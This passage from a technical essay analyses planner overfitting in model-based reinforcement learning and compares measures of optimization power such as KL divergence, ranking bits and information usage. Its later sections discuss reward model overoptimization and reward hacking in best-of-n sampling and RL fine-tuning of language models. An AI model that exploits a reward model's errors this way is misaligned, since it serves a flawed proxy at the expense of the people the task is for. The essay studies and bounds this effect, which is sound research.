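Li also considers a learner that can ask an expert how valuable each action is in a given state. If the expert's policy belongs to the class, the learner needs a number of samples polynomial in $\log|\Pi|$, the number of actions and the horizon, regardless of the spanning capacity. If it doesn't, the number of samples may have to grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity.

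## Does limiting the plans considered stop a planner from exploiting its model's errors?

A planner with an accurate simulator makes errors only because it runs the simulator a limited number of times. But a planner often has to learn its model from data. The employment agency could use its records to estimate how each offer changes a jobseeker's prospects, then adopt the policy that does best in the estimated model. The proxy is then the policy's predicted value, and the true value is what the policy achieves with real jobseekers.

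A planner that searches for the best policy according to its model favours policies whose value the model overestimates. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this *planner overfitting*. If capacity lets a planner exploit its model's errors, a planner with a poor model should do better in the real environment when it considers fewer policies.

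### How a shorter horizon removes policies

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) restricts the policies indirectly, by making the planner short-sighted. As in Ng and Jordan's setting, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$. The problem fixes the discount factor for judging policies, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner can use a smaller $\gamma$. Its effective horizon is then $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

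They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. The planner could choose any of these policies, depending on the model it learns. $\Pi_\gamma$ denotes the set of these policies, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.

With $\gamma = 0$, the planner ignores future rewards. It picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the model predicts, so $\Pi_0$ contains a single policy if there are no ties.

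Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set. For example, a policy that is optimal in some environment at $\gamma = 0.5$ is also optimal at $\gamma = 0.9$ in a slowed version of that environment, where at each step the state stays the same with probability 8/9 and otherwise changes as before. This is because every policy in the slowed environment at $\gamma = 0.9$ is worth exactly five times what it is worth in the original at $\gamma = 0.5$.

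When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the set contains at least $A^{S-2}$ of the $A^S$ possible policies, as long as some states have higher rewards than others. The proof uses an environment that moves the planner permanently to the state with the highest reward if it follows a given policy, and permanently to a state with a lower reward if it deviates. If future rewards have enough weight, following the policy is optimal however low its immediate rewards are. Only the actions in those two states are fixed in advance, so the policy can choose any action in the other $S-2$ states. With ten states and two actions, this gives at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

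### What a restriction gives up and what it prevents

Jiang and colleagues measure *planning loss*, the true value of the best of all policies minus the true value of the policy the planner chooses, at the starting state where this difference is largest. Unlike regret within the restricted class, planning loss includes the value lost by excluding good policies.

Their bound assumes that the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and has seen $n$ outcomes of every action in every state. Write $\tau = 1/(1-\gamma)$ for the planner's horizon and $\tau_{\text{eval}}$ for the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

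$$\text{planning loss} \;\le\; R_{\max}\,(\tau_{\text{eval}} - \tau) \;+\; 2R_{\max}\,\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2SA\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

The first term bounds how much a short-sighted planner could lose even with a perfect model, and it falls to zero as $\tau$ approaches the true horizon. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study this loss separately and identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit it.

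The second term bounds the harm from the model's errors. It shrinks with more data and grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, as in the bounds for finite classes. It also contains $\tau^2$. One factor of $\tau$ arises because a wrong prediction of the next state can make the planner misjudge all the rewards that follow, and the other because the planner can make such an error at every step. A longer horizon reduces the first term but increases the second, so the bound can be lowest at an intermediate horizon. More data moves that minimum towards longer horizons.

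Arumugam and colleagues show that the same trade-off applies to any restriction on policies. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy of all, $\rho$ the best policy in the restricted class $\Pi$, and $\hat\rho$ the policy in $\Pi$ that the model ranks highest. With $G$ for true value and $M$ for predicted value,

$$G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\rho) \;\le\; \big[G(\pi^*) - G(\rho)\big] \;+\; 2\max_{p\in\Pi}\big|G(p) - M(p)\big|.$$

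The first term is the value lost by considering only policies in $\Pi$, and the second is the earlier limit on regret, twice the largest error in the class. Adding policies to $\Pi$ can lower the first term and raise the second, but never the reverse. The inequality holds whatever the source of the model's errors, including systematic ones. Capacity matters only when the errors come from a finite sample, because it then limits how large the second term is likely to be.

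### U-shaped curves in small random problems

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action could lead to five of the ten states, with random probabilities, and average rewards lay between 0 and 1. The true discount factor was 0.99. For each problem, they built 1,000 data sets of 5 trajectories, and as many of 10, 20 and 50. Each trajectory had ten random actions. They fitted a model to each data set and planned in it with various values of $\gamma$.

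The planning loss was U-shaped, since lengthening the horizon at first raised the true value of the chosen policy and then lowered it. The best horizon was longer when there was more data. In a related experiment, where the planner saw 2 to 20 outcomes of every action in every state, the chosen policy's value in the model kept rising with $\gamma$, while its value in the real environment rose and then fell. Beyond that peak, a longer horizon lowered the real value as well as widening the gap between the two.

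Arumugam and colleagues reproduced the U-shaped curves on the same kind of problem, again with 1,000 data sets of each size. They also found that the bound is U-shaped only for a fairly narrow range of sample sizes. They report that it is lowest at $\gamma = 0$ with fewer than about 50,000 samples, and at the full horizon with more than about 900,000. Calculating the range directly from the formula gives a similar upper limit, but a lower limit of only about a hundred samples of each action in each state.

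Either way, the bound doesn't explain the measured curves. Fifty trajectories of ten steps give about 25 samples of each action in each state. With so few samples, the bound is lowest when the planner doesn't look ahead at all, but in the experiments some lookahead clearly helped. Even at its lowest, the bound allows a loss of more than 99, when no policy can be worth more than 100.

The bound is this loose partly because it greatly overstates the loss from using a short horizon. In these problems, always taking the action with the higher immediate reward earns about 0.67 per step on average, or roughly 67 in total. The average loss at $\gamma = 0$ is therefore at most about 33, whereas the first term of the bound is 99.

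### Fewer policies, or fewer steps for errors to build up?

The bound also gives reason to doubt that capacity is the main explanation. Going from one policy to all 1,024 multiplies the bound's second term by only about 1.4 (at 95% confidence). Lengthening the horizon from 10 steps to 100, with the number of policies fixed, multiplies the same term by 100 because of its factor $\tau^2$.

The number of policies may not change much either. Arumugam and colleagues held the rewards fixed, repeatedly drew random transition probabilities, and recorded which policies were optimal, stopping when 5,000 draws in a row produced no new ones. The count grew gradually with $\gamma$, and their fitted formula, $11e^{\gamma} - 10$, gives about 17 policies at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The much larger number that Jiang and colleagues prove includes policies that are optimal only in contrived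 environments, such as the one that permanently moves the agent to the best state for following the policy. Arumugam and colleagues also note that the bound's shape hardly depends on the count.

Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, explain the benefit of short horizons without mentioning the number of policies. A model's errors accumulate along the planned path, so a shorter path leads to less error. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same idea to set a horizon for each state, based on the largest accumulated error around it. In its experiments, this made learning significantly more efficient.

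Accumulated error can't be the whole explanation, though, because errors that are the same for every policy don't affect the choice, as with the oil-field plans that all rested on one estimate. A longer horizon increases both the number of policies that might be wrongly ranked above a better one and how far their errors can differ.

Jiang and colleagues' second bound, based on Rademacher complexity, doesn't separate these effects. It replaces the count with the complexity of a set of functions, one for each policy, that give the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. Every policy has a function in the set at every $\gamma$, but the functions become more alike as the horizon shrinks, and at $\gamma = 0$ they are identical. They found that this complexity rose steadily with $\gamma$ on average across 10,000 random problems, but they didn't prove that it must. The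 complexity depends on the size of the policies' values as well as their variety.

A cleaner test would keep the horizon at 100 steps and restrict the planner to sets of policies with different Rademacher complexity. That would be easy with only 1,024 policies, but neither group tried it. I doubt a random subset of 20 policies would work as well as the 20 or so that discounting favours, because most of the random ones would be poor. Discounting keeps policies with good immediate rewards, so its success depends on which policies it keeps as well as how many.

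### Random actions and smaller networks

Arumugam and colleagues tried two other restrictions. In the first, the planner had to assume that it would act at random some fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the details of the model. On the same ten-state problems, intermediate values of $\varepsilon$ worked best, and the best value fell as the data increased. The curves were almost a mirror image of those for discounting. Arumugam and colleagues suggest this may be because random actions make later states less predictable, so those states carry less weight in the plan. If so, forced randomness is another way of shortening the horizon, and the two experiments aren't independent evidence for capacity.

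The second restriction limited the size of the policy network and kept the horizon fixed. Arumugam and colleagues tested it on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft simulation with eight state variables and four actions. They collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps, trained a neural network to predict the next state, and then trained policies inside that learned model. Each policy was a network with one hidden layer, which they varied from 1 to 2,000 units. They averaged the results over 40 runs.

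Larger policy networks scored progressively higher in the learned model, but their performance in the real environment declined once the hidden layer had more than about 250 units. The learned model and the horizon were the same throughout, so this experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of policy class size. The rising scores in the model also rule out that the larger networks did worse in the real environment simply because they were harder to train.

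The link to capacity is still indirect. The number of hidden units is only a rough guide to how varied the trained policies can be. The model's errors also may not have been sampling errors, since it learned from eight million recorded steps. Its two hidden layers had only 32 units each, which may have been too few to represent the spacecraft's motion accurately. The data also came from a learner whose policy network had 16 hidden units, so larger policies may have flown the spacecraft into situations that the data rarely covered.

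### Penalizing large plans

A planner can also restrict itself by penalizing complex policies. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to planning when the state is only partly visible. Before each action, the planner draws $K$ scenarios, which fix the random numbers in advance as in Ng and Jordan's method. It then builds a tree of what could happen under those scenarios and searches the tree for a policy.

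A policy here is a smaller tree that specifies one action at each decision point it covers. Beyond those points, the planner follows a simple default policy. The size $|\pi|$ is the number of decision points covered, and the planner maximizes

$$\hat V(\pi) - \lambda|\pi|,$$

where $\hat V(\pi)$ is the policy's average total reward over the scenarios. It therefore adds a decision point only if doing so raises the average by more than $\lambda$. A branch that few scenarios reach can hardly affect the average, so the planner tends to leave it to the default policy.

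Ye and colleagues derive the penalty from a bound that holds for all policies in the tree at once. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that their bound selects, $\pi$ any policy to compare it with, $D$ the depth of the tree, $A$ the number of actions and $Z$ the number of possible observations. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G(\hat\pi) \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}G(\pi) - \frac{R_{\max}}{(1+\alpha)(1-\gamma)}\left[\frac{\ln(8/\delta) + |\pi|\ln(KDAZ)}{\alpha K} + (1-\alpha)\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{K}} + \gamma^D\right)\right].$$

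The first fraction in the square brackets is a complexity penalty that depends on the size of the comparison policy. If some small policy does well, the planner needs only about $|\pi|\ln(|\pi|AZ)$ scenarios to compete with it, however many larger policies the tree contains. Ye and colleagues contrast this with the VC bounds for policies, which depend on the whole class and don't improve when it contains a good small policy.

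The guarantee is still weak for moderate numbers of scenarios. Suppose rewards are at most 1, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\alpha = 1/2$, and the planner looks ten steps ahead with four actions and five possible observations. No policy can be worth more than 20. With 500 scenarios, the theoretical penalty is about 1.8 per decision point, so hardly any plan would be worth making. With 50,000 scenarios, it falls to about 0.03. At this $\alpha$, the factor $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$ also reduces the guarantee to a third of the comparison policy's value before the penalty is subtracted.

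Ye and colleagues found that as few as 500 scenarios could work well on some large problems, and their algorithm handled problems with up to $10^{56}$ states. It steered a driverless golf cart among pedestrians and formed part of the winning entry in a 2015 mine-detection contest. These results reflect the whole algorithm, including its search heuristics, but they also found that the penalty itself helped when overfitting occurred. That finding is useful here because the analysis assumes a correct simulator, so errors come from the limited number of scenarios rather than from a learned model whose predictions get worse at each step.

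### Inferring rewards from an expert

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner tries to infer the rewards that would explain an expert's actions. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities and is uncertain only about the rewards. They count the policies that could be optimal for some set of rewards and prove that this number never falls as $\gamma$ rises. It is one when $\gamma = 0$ and reaches at least $(A-1)^{S-1}S$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, under mild conditions.

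The number of policies starts at one only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state stays the same while the rewards vary. Otherwise, rewards could be chosen to make any policy optimal, even at $\gamma = 0$. The formula also guarantees little growth when there are only two actions, because it then equals the number of states. With four actions and 100 states, it guarantees about $10^{49}$ of the $10^{60}$ possible policies.

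Their bound on the loss has the same two parts as the one for learned transitions. They ran two standard algorithms on four kinds of grid-based task with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learned policy disagreed with the expert. As the discount factor used for learning, $\gamma$, increased, the number of errors fell and then rose, and the best $\gamma$ was below 0.99 for every amount of data tested. Choosing $\gamma$ by holding out a fifth of the expert's actions worked nearly as well as choosing it with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

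Because the learner knows the transitions, it doesn't accumulate errors in predicting future states, but errors in the inferred rewards still add up over a longer horizon. As the amount of expert data increased, the best discount factor first dropped sharply and then rose. This only partly fits the bound, under which more data should always favour a longer horizon.

### Longer plans in learned world models

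Recent planners use neural networks as *world models*, which predict the consequences of actions in a compressed description of the environment. *HaM-World* (2026) introduces one such model and tests how far ahead its planner should look. The planner samples 128 action sequences, keeps the 16 the model scores highest, and samples again around those, for six rounds. It then takes only the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens, and plans again.

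The test uses models already trained on 100,000 steps of simulated robot control and varies only the length of the plans. The table shows the average returns, along with the models' prediction error after 3 and 20 steps.

| Task | Return, 6 steps | Best return | Return, 20 steps | Prediction error, 3 steps | Prediction error, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 | 0.77 | 7.30 |
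| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 | 1.21 | 9.45 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 | 0.72 | 11.55 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 | 1.28 | 14.05 |

Real performance eventually falls on all four tasks as plans get longer, as it would if the planner were overfitting. But at least three other things change along with the number of possible plans. Prediction errors grow, and the two tasks where they grow by the largest factor, Finger and Reacher, also lose the most performance. The search gets weaker, because the same 128 samples have to cover sequences of 20 actions instead of 6. The proxy also changes, because it is the sum of the predicted rewards within the plan and an estimate of the rewards after it. A longer plan therefore relies more on predicted rewards and makes that final estimate from a less reliable prediction of the state.

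The planner's predicted returns could help distinguish a weak search from exploitation of the model's errors. If longer plans had lower predicted returns, the search would be failing to find plans that score well even under the model. If their predicted returns rose while real returns fell, as on Lunar Lander, the planner would be exploiting the model's errors. The horizon test reports only real returns, so it can't distinguish the two.

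*HaM-World* also reports an experiment that keeps the candidate plans and the search fixed and varies the model. In 600 situations, the new model and an established one, TD-MPC2, scored the same 64 sequences of actions. The new model's predictions of total reward were off by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.61 for TD-MPC2. The sequence it scored highest was truly the best of the 64 in 33% of cases, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2, and its average regret was 0.33, compared with 0.67. The more accurate model had about half the regret with the same number of plans, so the number of plans alone can't determine how much a planner loses to its model's errors.

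## How does capacity compare with other measures of optimization power?

Capacity measures the optimization power of a search by the hypothesis class the search covers. Other researchers measure optimization power by how unusual the selected option is. The two approaches often give similar numbers, but they can disagree about which of two searches optimizes a proxy harder.

### One search, four numbers

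Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and we keep the highest-scoring one. This is *best-of-n sampling*, and the simplest measure of its optimization power is $n$, here 1,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general measure in a 2008 forum post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. It takes the outcome that a process achieved, finds the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high, and converts the fraction to bits:

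$$\text{ranking bits} = \log_2\frac{1}{\text{fraction ranked at least as high}}.$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post, gives an example in which the second best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight rank at least that high. The best of 1,000 answers counts as about 10 bits. Yudkowsky also applies the idea to plans, using the fraction of all possible plans whose expected value is at least as high as the chosen one's.

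A third measure is the *KL divergence*. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model writes answer $y$ when nobody selects among its answers, and $\pi(y)$ the probability that the whole procedure returns $y$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The result is in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In a 2022 OpenAI post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao used this quantity to measure "how much optimization we have done".

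For best-of-n, we can calculate it from ranks alone. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible answers, weighted by probability, that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the highest of $n$ answers, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$. So

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln(nu^{n-1})\big] = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

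The fourth number comes from the finite-class bound $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which measures a class of $N$ options by $\ln N$.

| Measure | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Sample size $n$ | 1,000 |
| Ranking bits | 10 bits |
| KL divergence | 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) |
| Logarithm of class size | 6.9 nats (10 bits) |

The KL divergence is about one nat lower because it compares the winner with everything the model might have written, not only the 1,000 answers it wrote. A procedure that returned a random answer from the top thousandth of the model's possible answers would have a KL divergence of exactly $\ln 1{,}000$, but the best of 1,000 random answers falls outside that top thousandth about 37% of the time.

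The number of ranking bits also depends on whether we rank options by the proxy or by true value. In the earlier Gaussian example, where true value and error contribute equally, the best-scoring of 1,000 options has an average true value of 2.29 standard deviations, and about one option in 90 has a true value at least that high. The search has exerted 10 bits of optimization on the proxy, but an option with that true value counts for only 6.5 bits when ranked by true value.

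Measuring a selection this way requires a base distribution, and critics of ranking bits have focused on that choice. The post *How to measure optimisation power* asks what exactly counts as a random try. Any readable answer scores hundreds of bits compared with random strings of letters, but it may score none compared with the model's own output. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default distribution is essentially the entire problem. A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure doesn't depend on the number of trials, so someone who copies the best answer from a book gets as many bits as someone who finds it by search.

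### Why does the logarithm of n keep appearing?

Picking one option out of $n$ equally likely ones takes $\ln n$ nats of information. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, connect this information to the proxy gap. They consider an analyst who computes $m$ estimates from the same noisy data and reports one of them. Their *information usage* $I$ is the mutual information between the estimates and the analyst's choice, meaning how much the estimates reduce our uncertainty about which one the analyst will report. If every error satisfies the condition used for finite classes, with scale $s$, then

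$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy gap}]\big| \le s\sqrt{2I}.$$

If the analyst decides what to report before seeing the data, both $I$ and the expected gap are zero. If the estimates are independent, equally good and identically distributed, and the analyst reports the highest, $I = \ln m$, which gives the finite-class bound again. If the analyst instead reports one of the $m_0$ highest at random, $I = \ln(m/m_0)$.

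The KL divergence can take the place of $\ln N$ in the same way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof based on a standard inequality, which holds for any function $f$ and any two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Let $Q$ be the base distribution, $P$ the distribution after selection, and $f$ the proxy's error multiplied by $\lambda$. If the errors in the model's unselected answers are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, dividing by $\lambda$ gives

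$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{error}] \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2}.$$

The derivation of the finite-class bound ended with the same expression, with $\ln N$ in place of KL. Choosing the best $\lambda$ gives a bound of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For the best of 1,000 answers, this bound is $3.44s$, compared with $3.72s$ for the bound based on class size. The largest of 1,000 independent Gaussian errors averages $3.24s$.

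Aouad and colleagues apply the inequality to true value instead of error. If true values in the base distribution are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, selection can't raise their average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. So a small KL divergence limits how much optimizing a proxy can help as well as how much it can harm.

### Available and exercised optimization

A choice among $N$ options can carry at most $\ln N$ nats of information, so the logarithm of the class size is the most optimization that a search of the class could apply. Capacity measures this available optimization, with a discount for overlapping options, whereas ranking bits, KL divergence and information usage measure how much optimization a particular search applied.

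Capacity can rank searches in the opposite order from another measure of optimization power. Suppose one search picks at random from the better-scoring half of a million options, and another picks the best-scoring of 16. All the options are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $s$.

| | Better half of 1,000,000 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
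| Available: $\ln N$ | 13.8 nats | 2.8 nats |
| Exercised: information usage | 0.7 nats | 2.8 nats |
| Bound on the gap from $\ln N$ | $5.26s$ | $2.35s$ |
| Bound on the gap from information usage | $1.18s$ | $2.35s$ |
| Actual expected gap | $0.80s$ | $1.77s$ |

The search with much less capacity has more than twice the gap.

A thorough search can also use little of the available optimization if the best option is obvious. Russo and Zou show that the same learning procedure uses less information, and has less bias, when the signal in the data is stronger. In the employment agency's trial with ten groups, for example, the class has 1,024 rules, or 6.9 nats, whatever effect the programme has. If the programme is useless, all the rules are equally likely to win, so the agency's choice reflects 6.9 nats of noise.

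If the programme instead raises earnings by £10,000 in half the groups and lowers them by £10,000 in the others, the agency makes the right decision for any given group more than 99% of the time. It selects the same rule nearly every time, so the information usage is about 0.4 nats. This gives a bound on the gap of about £700, compared with £2,900 from the size of the class. The actual gap is about £70.

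But to calculate information usage, the agency would have to know how its choice would vary if it repeated the trial many times, whereas it can calculate capacity before the search begins.

### Duplicate answers

The formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound when answers can repeat. Many earlier papers had treated it as exact.

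In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the reward model prefers one of them. The best of 1,000 samples is then almost certain to be the preferred output. The formula gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, but the true value is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for any number of samples. Ranking bits also give one bit, because the preferred output is in the top half.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is off by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ if no output has a probability above $\delta$. When $\delta$ is one in 100 million, the formula is accurate to within 0.02 nats for the best of 1,000 outputs. Individual long answers are often this improbable, so exact repeats are rare.

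Rademacher complexity discounts near-duplicate outputs, but KL divergence does not. Suppose the model with two outputs adds a long random reference number to each, and the reward model's score depends very slightly on that number. Almost every output is now unique, and the KL divergence for the best of 1,000 rises to 5.9 nats, most of which comes from choosing a reference number.

### A larger KL divergence with a smaller gap

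Moving further from the base distribution doesn't always produce a larger proxy gap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a counterexample with three outputs. The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026, but the calculation is correct and short enough to check by hand.

All three outputs have a true value of 0. The proxy score is 1 for output 2 and 0 for the others, so a policy's proxy gap is the probability that it produces output 2. Each of two classes contains the base policy and one alternative.

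| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from base | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, in both classes | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Alternative in class A | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Alternative in class B | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Class A extends about 20 times as far from the base policy as class B does, but its largest gap is smaller (1/3 versus 0.4). The alternative in class A moves probability away from the output that the proxy overrates, so the base policy has the largest gap in that class. Neither class has any regret, since every policy has a true value of 0.

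The KL divergence limits how much the gap can change, but not whether it rises or falls. If the proxy's errors lie in an interval of width $W$, *Pinsker's inequality* implies that the gap differs from the base policy's gap by at most $W\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With $W = 1$, the gap can change by at most 0.37 in class A and 0.08 in class B. It actually falls by 0.18 in class A and rises by 0.07 in class B.

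Wahi also proves that if one class contains another, its worst-case gap is at least as large, because every policy in the smaller class also belongs to the larger one. This proof is correct too, but neither class in the example contains the other, so the result doesn't show which has the larger worst-case gap.

The result also does not establish which search will return the option with the larger gap. Adding a clearly superior option can nearly eliminate the winner's expected gap, as in the example with three equal alternatives. A search of a larger class may also run out of time before finding the worst option in that class.

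A second example from Wahi keeps the class fixed and changes the proxy's error. The class contains every distribution over five outputs. One proxy greatly overrates an output that the base policy produces half the time, and another greatly overrates one that it produces 0.5% of the time. The largest gap in the class is 0.9 for both proxies, but always producing the overrated output takes 0.7 nats under the first and 5.3 under the second. Best-of-n needs 7 samples to return that output 99% of the time under the first proxy and 919 under the second. As n grows, true value falls from the start under the first proxy, but under the second it rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at 8 samples and then falls towards 0.10.

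### Equal KL, unequal access to rare errors

Two policies can also have the same KL divergence but very different chances of producing a rare output. Suppose the base model writes a certain faulty answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it extremely highly. A policy with a KL divergence of 1 nat can produce that answer about 9.5% of the time. Best-of-6 also stays within 1 nat, but it can't make any answer more than six times as likely, so it returns the faulty one at most six times in a million.

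The *chi-squared divergence* distinguishes these policies. It is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over the answers that the new policy produces, minus 1, so it weights large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. It is about 2.3 for best-of-6 and about 9,000 for the other policy.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes how much a policy can raise the probability of an action that has a small probability $\delta$ under the base policy. Under a fixed KL limit, the new probability can be on the order of $1/\ln(1/\delta)$, but under a fixed chi-squared limit it can only be on the order of $\sqrt\delta$. With a chi-squared limit of 1, the one-in-a-million answer can reach a probability of only about 0.1%.

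This difference affects what researchers can guarantee about a policy. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Audrey Huang and co-workers with showing that penalizing chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that penalizing KL can't. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues analyze best-of-n by how well the base model covers high-quality answers. They prove that best-of-n with an ideal $n$ can be optimal if the coverage is good enough, but that a large $n$ leads to reward hacking.

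### KL as the horizontal axis

Much of the interest in KL as a measure of optimization comes from experiments on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized language models against these proxies. They then plotted the gold score, standing in for true value, against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and fitted

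$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha' - \beta'\ln d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

The two methods gave different curves, with reinforcement learning using far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement and the same overoptimization. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL works well for tracking a single method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. They point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither score, which adds KL without optimizing anything. A small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially. The curves for the two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold score against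 proxy score. In the comments on leogao's *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum summary of the paper, Gao told a reader that the paper used KL mostly because earlier work had.

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and the gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL. If a richer policy class allowed more exploitation of the proxy, the larger policy should have had a wider gap. In the Lunar Lander experiment, by contrast, larger policy networks did worse in the real environment. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it covers only two network sizes and parameter count is a poor guide to capacity. The larger model also started from a better base distribution, so the policy class was not the only difference.

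Researchers have continued to use KL in this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models in the study relied more on simple features such as answer length, so a less capable policy isn't always less prone to proxy errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, still describes overoptimization in terms of KL distance and notes that training methods differ in how much KL they use. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats a larger KL as desirable when the reward model is accurate, and as a trade-off only when the reward model makes errors.

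The strongest recent support comes from Aouad and colleagues, who put KL and the amount of training data into one formula. In their model, $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers provide the only information about true value, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain in average true value is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\,\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from the optimization exercised. The second is close to a finite-class bound, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about answers outside the comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1/1000$, the bound stops rising at 6.4 nats. Ten times as much data would add only 2.3 nats.

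Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on data by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recording the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each model, for $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and one based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguished between them. A formula based on $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%. A second optimization method gave similar results, but it only reweighted the same samples, so the experiments don't address Gao and colleagues' objection to comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

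*CriticHack* (2026) provides evidence against relying on distance alone. It trained robot policies on several reward signals and measured how far each final policy had moved from the initial one. Some policies ended at nearly the same KL distance, and the paper concludes that distance doesn't explain why their outcomes differed. Outcomes could still vary smoothly with KL distance for each reward signal, but KL distance is a poor guide to how well a policy will do without knowing which signal it was trained on.

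The measures also differ in what we need to know to compute them.

| Measure | What it describes | Needs a base distribution? | Discounts duplicates? | Can we compute it for a large model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln N$ | The class | No | No | Only if we can count the options |
| VC dimension | The class | No | Yes, if options behave identically | Usually only as a bound |
| Rademacher complexity | The class on given data | No, but it needs data | Yes, including near-duplicates | Rarely exactly, because finding the best match to coin flips is hard |
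| Information usage | The choice and the noise behind it | No, but it needs the distribution of the data | Exact duplicates, if we break ties at random | Rarely, because it depends on how the choice varies across data sets |
| Ranking bits | The outcome achieved | Yes | Exact duplicates, if the base gives them no extra probability | By sampling, unless the outcome is very rare |
| $n$ in best-of-n | The sampling procedure | Yes, to draw samples from | No | Yes, because we choose it |
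| KL divergence | The distribution after selection | Yes | Exact duplicates only | Yes, by sampling, if both models give output probabilities; for best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues' estimator needs only the base model's |

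## What if the proxy is wrong in ways that more data would not fix?

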